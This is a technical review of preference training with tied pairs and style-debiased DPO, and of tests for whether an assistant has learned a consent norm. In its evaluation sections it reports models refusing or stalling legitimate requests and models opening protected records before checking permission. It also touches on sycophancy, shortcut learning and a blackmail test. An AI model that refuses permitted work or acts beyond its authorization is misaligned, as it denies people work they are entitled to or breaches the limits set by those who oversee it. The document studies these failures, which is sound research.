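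High accuracy under reversed correlations can be misleading, because a model that has learned to penalize emojis would also score well there. Moya and colleagues therefore also used tests where the spurious features carry no information. In their log-linear simulation, accuracy on this kind of test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 chosen ones. On data like the training set, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2% when they used all 500 ties, because the model gave up a feature that still predicts the label there.

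Choosing ties by margin risks selecting pairs that are not true ties. Suppose a model rewrites an acceptable reply and changes "I haven't sent the file" to "I've sent a short summary instead," and the developer mistakenly labels the two replies as tied. A well-trained assistant would strongly prefer the first, so this false tie would have one of the largest margins in the pool, and the procedure would select it. Training would then teach the assistant that sending a summary is as good as withholding the file. The developer should check the selected ties by hand, starting with the largest margins. The true ties among them also show which irrelevant differences affect the assistant's preferences.

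### Ties that are already in the data

Methods that use the model's own responses as losers often produce ties by accident. In DITTO, for example, even responses that already follow the norm count as losers. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) deal with this problem when teaching models new facts. They first train a model on documents containing the facts, then run DPO with a reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser.

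In the first experiment, on questions about long stories, about two thirds of the losing answers were factually correct and differed from the winner only in style. Ordinary DPO pushes the model away from those answers, and so away from facts it has just learned. To prevent this, a second language model checks each losing answer and reverses the pair's label only if the answer is correct, so that the trained model's own answer becomes the winner.

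Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the losing answer is wrong. Each reversed pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For example, if two of five pairs contain a factual difference, the other three each get a weight of 2/3. If the style difference is the same in all five pairs, the pushes toward the reference answers' style add up to $2-3\times\tfrac23=0$, while the push toward correct facts remains.

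The next table shows Llama 3 8B's best accuracy on the story questions with each method, all at the same learning rate. SamPO is a version of DPO that removes the effect of length by comparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer.

| Preference training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2 |
| IPO | 55.7 |
| DPO | 56.0 |
| KTO | 56.1 |
| SamPO | 57.3 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2 |

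Correcting for length alone gave a smaller gain than correcting for style as a whole. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over only three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. When Yamamoto and Kawahara dropped the pairs with correct losing answers instead of reversing them, accuracy was 55.8%, but they also used a higher learning rate.

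The effect was much larger on questions about facts that change over time, where 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after DPO and 98.2% after style-debiased DPO. These figures come from one run with Llama 3.1 8B, but two other models showed the same pattern.

In the equation for $v_s$, reversed labels cancel the mean difference, $\mu_s$, while random labels increase the resistance, $M_{ss}$. Yamamoto and Kawahara prove that the style terms cancel only at the start of training. In the worked example, canceling the mean difference in length would leave its correlation with the causal feature, so length would end up with a negative weight. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit this kind of drift by training briefly at a low learning rate. Their main comparisons do not include random labels, so they don't show which method works better.

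For the consent norm, suppose the assistant already withholds Mr. Ruiz's file in 30% of its responses, and the developer pairs each response with a demonstration that withholds it. The response breaks the rule in 70% of the pairs, so each pair in the remaining 30% would get a reversed label and a weight of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The developer could also drop those pairs or treat them as ties. Any of these should be better than teaching the assistant that its acceptable replies are wrong.

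### Other repairs

Some methods change the loss to correct for one specific spurious feature, for instance by penalizing length. They need no new data, but they leave every other spurious feature in place. Yamamoto and Kawahara's result with SamPO suggests that the remaining features can matter a lot when the two sets of answers come from different writers.

RRM, a method from 2025 for training reward models, is closer to tie training. It adds neutral pairs and gives each a soft label, which tells the reward model that neither response is better. The loss for a soft label of one half is

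$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

This equals the average loss of a tie with random labels, so the two methods push a given pair in the same direction. A soft label has less noise, but random labels work with an ordinary DPO program. Moya and colleagues regard the methods as complementary. In *Selective Tie Learning*, they point out that RRM and a similar method for length bias keep many of their added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training. Choosing the most useful pairs could reduce it.

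Another option is to extend the loss to represent ties, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* does. A developer who already has a working DPO pipeline can try tied pairs without this change.

### What a developer has to know

To make a tied pair, someone has to judge that two replies are equally good, but doesn't have to list how they differ. If the replies vary in length, tone and layout, the pair can reduce the model's reliance on all three, as well as on other differences that nobody thought of. This is an advantage over writing pairs in which the better reply is deliberately shorter or less flattering, which only works for features the developer can name.

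Moya and colleagues describe three ways to obtain ties, depending on how much the developer knows:

- If the spurious feature is known, edit it directly. For flattery, pair "I haven't sent the file, because Mr. Ruiz has not consented" with the same reply plus "You're right to keep things moving, Dana."
- If there are only suspects, rewrite the reply along several of them, such as length, tone and formatting, while preserving its content.
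- If there are no suspects, use responses written for other prompts. Two answers about the weather are about equally useless to Dana, and they may differ in many ways.

Annotators also produce ties whenever they say that two responses are equally good, and using these pairs costs little.

The ties needn't be exact. In a simulation, Moya and colleagues let the two members of each tie differ slightly in causal features, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious features. The ties still sharply reduced the spurious weights and brought the causal weights closer to what they would have been without any spurious features.

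Near-ties work, and labeling them at random takes less effort than working out which reply is slightly better. Random labels also avoid the influence of spurious features, which is strongest on close calls. An annotator who is a little impressed by length will tend to pick the longer of two nearly equal replies, and those labels would strengthen the bias that the pairs were supposed to remove.

The same weakness can affect judgments that two replies are tied. If a reviewer misses that one reply leaks a customer's address in a polite aside, the tie teaches the model that the leak doesn't matter. Tie training can't correct errors that even the best available reviewers would miss, but it can help when careful review of the whole dataset is too expensive. Suppose hurried annotators who are swayed by confident wording label 50,000 pairs, while an expert has time to check only 1,000. If the expert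 selects pairs of equally good replies that differ in how confident they sound, training on them reduces the model's reliance on the wording that misled the annotators.

It is easier to judge whether two replies are equal on a narrow norm than in overall quality, but a developer should still be careful about what else differs between them. Two replies that both withhold the file are tied with respect to consent, even if only one offers to ask Mr. Ruiz. Labeling that pair at random would also weaken any preference for the offer that the model had learned from the rest of the data. The two replies should therefore be equal in everything the developer wants the assistant to care about. The ties should also cover requests where the recorded answer is "yes," or the model may learn that flattery is irrelevant only when it refuses.

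The theorems apply to log-linear models whose weights change little during training. Experiments on neural networks and language models show the same general pattern outside those conditions, but the main language model experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. The researchers also created all the spurious correlations themselves so that they would know exactly which features were irrelevant, which is seldom possible with real preferences. Neither paper measures whether ties make a model less wordy or less sycophantic in ordinary conversation, or whether they help it follow a norm.

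Tied pairs also address only part of the problem of sycophancy. Each pair contains different replies to the same request, so ties can teach a model that praising Dana doesn't make a reply better, but they don't teach it to ignore the remark in her request that Mr. Ruiz surely won't mind. Irpan and colleagues' consistency training varies the request instead, so a developer worried about sycophancy may need both methods.

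## Testing whether a model has learned the norm

The usual way to test a trained model is to set aside part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterward. This test can't distinguish a model that has learned the norm from one that has learned a shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same coincidences. Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 requests for customer files, and the rule "withhold the file if and only if the recipient is a broker" gives the right action in 960 of them. A model that has learned only this rule scores 96%, and so does a model that has learned the consent norm but makes random errors on 4% of requests.

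In general, the accuracies of two rules $f$ and $g$ can differ by no more than the share of test cases on which the rules disagree:

$$\lvert \text{acc}(f)-\text{acc}(g)\rvert \le P\big(f(x)\neq g(x)\big)$$

On the 40 requests where the rules disagree, the first model gets none right and the second gets about 38. Holding out ten times as many requests would measure both accuracies more precisely, but the rules would still disagree on only 4% of them. A useful test therefore needs many more requests on which the rules disagree.

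### Checking the data before training

The check that takes the least compute uses the small style classifier suggested earlier instead of a language model. The classifier picks the acceptable reply in held-out pairs, using only features such as length, greetings and apologies. If no such feature predicts the label, it will be right about half the time. On 1,000 pairs, chance alone rarely produces accuracy above 53%, so 60% is a clear warning that style predicts the label.

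Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, ran this check on a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. They gave their classifier only the length of each description and the identity of the AI model that wrote it. It scored 65.8 out of 100, while 7-billion-parameter models trained on the full descriptions, some with access to the video, scored about 67. The classifier still scored 64.4 on pairs of similar length, so controlling for length would not have solved the problem. Each AI model had a recognizable style, and people preferred some models' descriptions much more often than others'.

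A related check hides the fact that should decide the answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that suits a particular user's interests with one that ignores them. Models given no information about the user still chose correctly up to 76% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one user wants and what most people want, and they report finding no stylistic shortcut. For the consent norm, a developer could delete the consent field and any emails about consent, then test whether a classifier can still predict the right action from the rest of the request.

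In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) test AI agents in simulated companies. Each request appears twice, and whether it is allowed depends only on a record that the agent has to look up. To check that the wording didn't give the answer away, they tested a classifier that saw only the initial text. It got 50% of the cases right and never got both halves of a pair right. It scored 75% on four older pairs whose wording did give the answer away, which confirmed that it could find such clues.

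### Ready-made pairs of safe and unsafe requests

After training, a developer can start with public tests such as *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person."

The results show why a test needs both safe and unsafe questions, since Llama 2 and Mistral 7B would each have looked excellent on one set alone. Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully or partly refused all of the unsafe questions but also 59.6% of the safe ones. Mistral 7B refused only 1.6% of the safe questions, but it also refused only 36% of the unsafe ones.

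Current models refuse almost none of XSTest's safe questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 and found that they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Neither Jordan nor López-Ávila and colleagues used XSTest's unsafe half, so a model that answered every question would have received a perfect score on the half they used.

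Jordan also found that some refusals come from a filter run by the provider rather than from the model. On another set of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model refused 6.2%. Developers should count blocked requests and model refusals separately, because better training examples won't change the filter.

A near-perfect score on XSTest's safe questions doesn't show that an agent will do the legitimate work people ask of it, because each XSTest prompt is a single English question with no records to check or tools to use. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds conversations with several turns, and *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests agents at the point where they must decide whether to act. On SteerBench-Work, models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

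### Contrast sets

Public tests are unlikely to cover a company's own consent rule, so the developer will have to write some cases. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe how. They define the local decision boundary around a test item $x$ as the set of all nearby items together with their right answers:

$$\{(x',y') \;:\; d(x,x')<\epsilon\}$$

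Here $y'$ is the right answer for $x'$, $d$ measures how different two items are, and $\epsilon$ is a small limit on that difference. A contrast set is a sample from this set, usually chosen so that the right answer changes. Gardner and colleagues had no good formula for measuring $d$ between pieces of ordinary language, so they relied on experts to judge which changes were small.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten existing datasets. The editors were researchers who knew each task well, and in most cases they had built the original dataset. The paper recommends listing the abilities the dataset is meant to test, then editing test items to target those abilities. The editors worked without seeing a model's answers, to avoid tailoring the test to one model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took about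 a week of work.

The next table shows results for some of the best models of the time. A model's consistency score is the share of sets in which it gets the original and every edited version right.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
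| Whether a sentence fits two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| What a prepositional phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items weren't much harder for people, who scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. In the last task, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency," so that the final phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks. The model rarely got both versions right, which suggests it based its choice mainly on the words before the phrase.

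Consistency scores are lower than ordinary accuracy even for a model that makes only random errors. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 items right, and the items form 250 sets of four. If its errors are independent, it passes about 66% of the sets (0.9⁴). If each of the 100 errors falls in a different set, it passes 60%, and if the errors fill 25 sets, it passes 90%. A developer should therefore compare consistency scores only between models tested on the same sets.

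Evaluators also have to score each set before averaging, as *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) does for pairs. Suppose an assistant sends the file in both cases for half the pairs and withholds it in both cases for the other half. It is right in 50% of the cases that call for sending and 50% of those that call for withholding. Multiplying these averages gives 25%, even though the assistant passed none of the pairs.

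Models from 2026 still do poorly on difficult pairs about permission. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs in which an agent should carry out a request in one half and refuse it in the other. The right choice depended on who had written a document or what the user had permission to do. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

| Information given to the model | Both halves right | Acted in neither | Acted in both | Both halves wrong |
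|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deciding fact | 5.8 | 34.4 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| Author and permissions | 49.3 | 36.2 | 13.6 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the model cannot tell the two halves of a pair apart, so it can pass only by luck. Adding the facts greatly reduced unauthorized actions but barely changed the share of pairs in which the model did nothing. In a sample of the failures on authorized requests, the model refused 22% of the time by citing sensitive material, such as personnel data. A developer who sees many pairs in the "neither" column should add examples in which the assistant ought to act.

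GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 11 model configurations, passed 59.8% of the 100 paired tasks in Zhao and Lin's main test, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. They failed in different ways. Astra explicitly declined or put off 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Neon completed 91.7% of them, but in 34.3% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. It always went on to refuse the forbidden action, and its score would be 92.7% if opening the record early didn't count as a failure. A developer testing the consent norm therefore has to decide first whether the assistant may open Mr. Ruiz's file before checking his consent.

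These scores are low partly by design, because Zhao and Lin used models' results to help decide which tasks to keep. On 24 other tasks, which they finalized before running any of the tested models, Astra passed 93.1% and Neon 79.2%. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that using a model to remove pairs with doubtful labels raises scores instead.

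A further experiment suggests testing the model with and without a reminder. On 12 tasks that restricted what the agent could read, four models had pass rates between 30.6% and 86.1%. The rates rose to between 97.2% and 100% when the prompt listed the checks to make, but not their results. If a reminder helps this much, the model can already apply the norm but doesn't notice when it is relevant. In that case, examples from more varied situations may help more than examples of more unacceptable actions.

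### Reversing the correlation

If the developer suspects a particular shortcut, reversing it is a more direct test. Suppose most training requests without consent name a broker, and most with consent name someone else. The developer writes test requests in which every request that names a broker has consent and every other request lacks it, then compares the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on requests that follow the training pattern without exception.

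In a simple model of the shortcut, the assistant goes by the recipient in a share $r$ of cases and otherwise applies the norm with accuracy $a$. Its accuracies are then

$$A_{\text{same}}=r+(1-r)a,\qquad A_{\text{reversed}}=(1-r)a$$

The difference between the two accuracies is $r$. If accuracy falls from 95% to 65%, the assistant relies on the recipient in 30% of cases and applies the norm correctly in about 93% of the others. When the recipient has no relation to consent, the assistant should score 80%, halfway between the two. This third score is worth checking because a model can also learn to use the feature backward or in some more complicated way, as one apparently did in the hotel test.

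Yang and colleagues ran a version of this test on pairs in which people had preferred the description from the model that usually lost. The trained judges scored between 20 and 42 on these pairs, where random guessing would score about 50. But only one person had labeled each pair, and selecting exceptions also selects labeling mistakes. Writing reversed cases and checking their labels avoids this problem.

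Reliance on a shortcut can also change during training. *WorldPM* (2025) describes a preference model that quickly learned to judge pairs in which people preferred the longer response. Its accuracy on pairs in which they preferred the shorter one started at only 57% and improved gradually. A developer who finds a shortcut should test several saved versions of the model before concluding that the data caused it.

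### Moving away from the training situations

Contrast sets and reversed correlations use situations like those in training, so a model can pass them by learning a rule that holds only in those situations. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training on harmless counterparts of political requests reduced needless refusals on similar requests but not on XSTest. Anthropic found that training on near-copies of its blackmail test generalized less well than training on advice.

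The scoring should be independent of the training data too. López-Ávila and colleagues used the same guard model to check training responses and to detect refusals in the test. If a model used for both makes systematic mistakes, the trained model can learn them and be scored as correct for repeating them.

For the consent norm, the developer could increase the distance in steps:

| What changes | Test request | Right action |
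|---|---|---|
| Names | Another employee asks for another customer's file to go to a bank, and the record says "no." | Withhold |
| Where the fact appears | The field says "yes," but notes from yesterday's phone call say the customer changed his mind. | Withhold |
| The action | Dana asks the assistant to read the file aloud to a broker on the phone, without consent. | Don't read it |
| The workplace | A clinic's assistant gets a request to send a patient's records to an insurer, and the patient has agreed. | Send |
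| Whether the norm applies | Dana asks for the company's public brochure to go to the broker. | Send |

The step at which accuracy drops shows how far the norm carries over. Siu and colleagues moved their tests from a consulting firm to a hospital and found much the same pattern of failures, including many pairs in which the model acted in neither case. The right answer may be less obvious in cases farther from training, so several people should answer each distant case first, and the developer should drop any on which they disagree.

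### An experiment to compare the kinds of example

These tests can show whether one model follows the norm better than another, but not which part of the training data made the difference. To find that out, an experimenter could take 1,000 situations about customer files, half of which call for sending the file. Four copies of the same model would each train on all 1,000, with two replies of similar length to every request, so the number of situations and the amount of text would be the same for all four.

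| Group | Replies to each request |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Two acceptable replies |
| Matched pairs | One acceptable reply, and a copy edited only enough to break the norm |
| Mismatched pairs | The same acceptable reply, and an unacceptable reply written for a different request |
| Pairs and ties | Matched pairs for 700 requests, and two equally acceptable replies for 300 |

The mismatched replies should be swapped only between requests that call for the same action. Otherwise, a reply that wrongly withholds one customer's file could become the correct reply to a request about another customer's file.

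All four groups can use the same loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

where the SFT term covers every acceptable reply. The weight $\lambda$ is zero for demonstrations, which have nothing to compare, and the same positive number for the other groups. Each tie enters the DPO term in both orders. The mismatched group is the control for the loss, because it differs from the matched group only in which unacceptable reply goes with which request. The experimenter should try equally many learning rates for each group and compare models that have moved about equally far from the reference policy. Otherwise one group may do better only because it trained harder.

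The data should also contain two known shortcuts. For the first, the experimenter could make nine in ten requests without consent name a broker in every group. Action pairs can't correct a shortcut in the requests, so matched pairs should have no special advantage when the experimenter reverses the pattern. For the second, the experimenter could delete the apologies from some of the unacceptable replies, so that apologizing predicts an acceptable reply. The ties, whose replies would differ in apologies, should reduce the model's reliance on this second shortcut.

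The main measure would be the share of 500 new contrast sets that each model passes by acting correctly in every case. McNemar's test, which Siu and colleagues used, compares two models using only the sets that exactly one of them passes. If the matched model alone passes 60 sets and the mismatched model alone passes 35, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the models were equally good. The test accounts only for chance in the choice of test cases, so each group also needs several training runs. When Siu and colleagues repeated their test on the same models, a single run still differed from the average of five by 3 points.

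| Result on new contrast sets | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs beat mismatched pairs, which do no better than demonstrations. | The close match teaches the norm, and careful editing is worth its cost. |
| Matched and mismatched pairs do equally well, and both beat demonstrations. | Unacceptable replies or the DPO term help, but matching doesn't. |
| Mismatched pairs beat matched pairs. | Close matching may be causing likelihood displacement, so the loss needs attention first. |
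| Demonstrations do at least as well as every other group. | A second acceptable reply is worth as much as an unacceptable one. |
| Adding ties helps only when apologies favor the wrong reply. | Ties remove the shortcut but don't otherwise teach the norm. |

A fifth group could train on 2,000 situations with one demonstration each. If this group did better than all the others, a developer should spend the money on new situations instead of second replies to existing ones. The experiment should also cover at least one norm that the model often breaks before training and one that it rarely breaks, because unacceptable examples may help mainly with the first kind.
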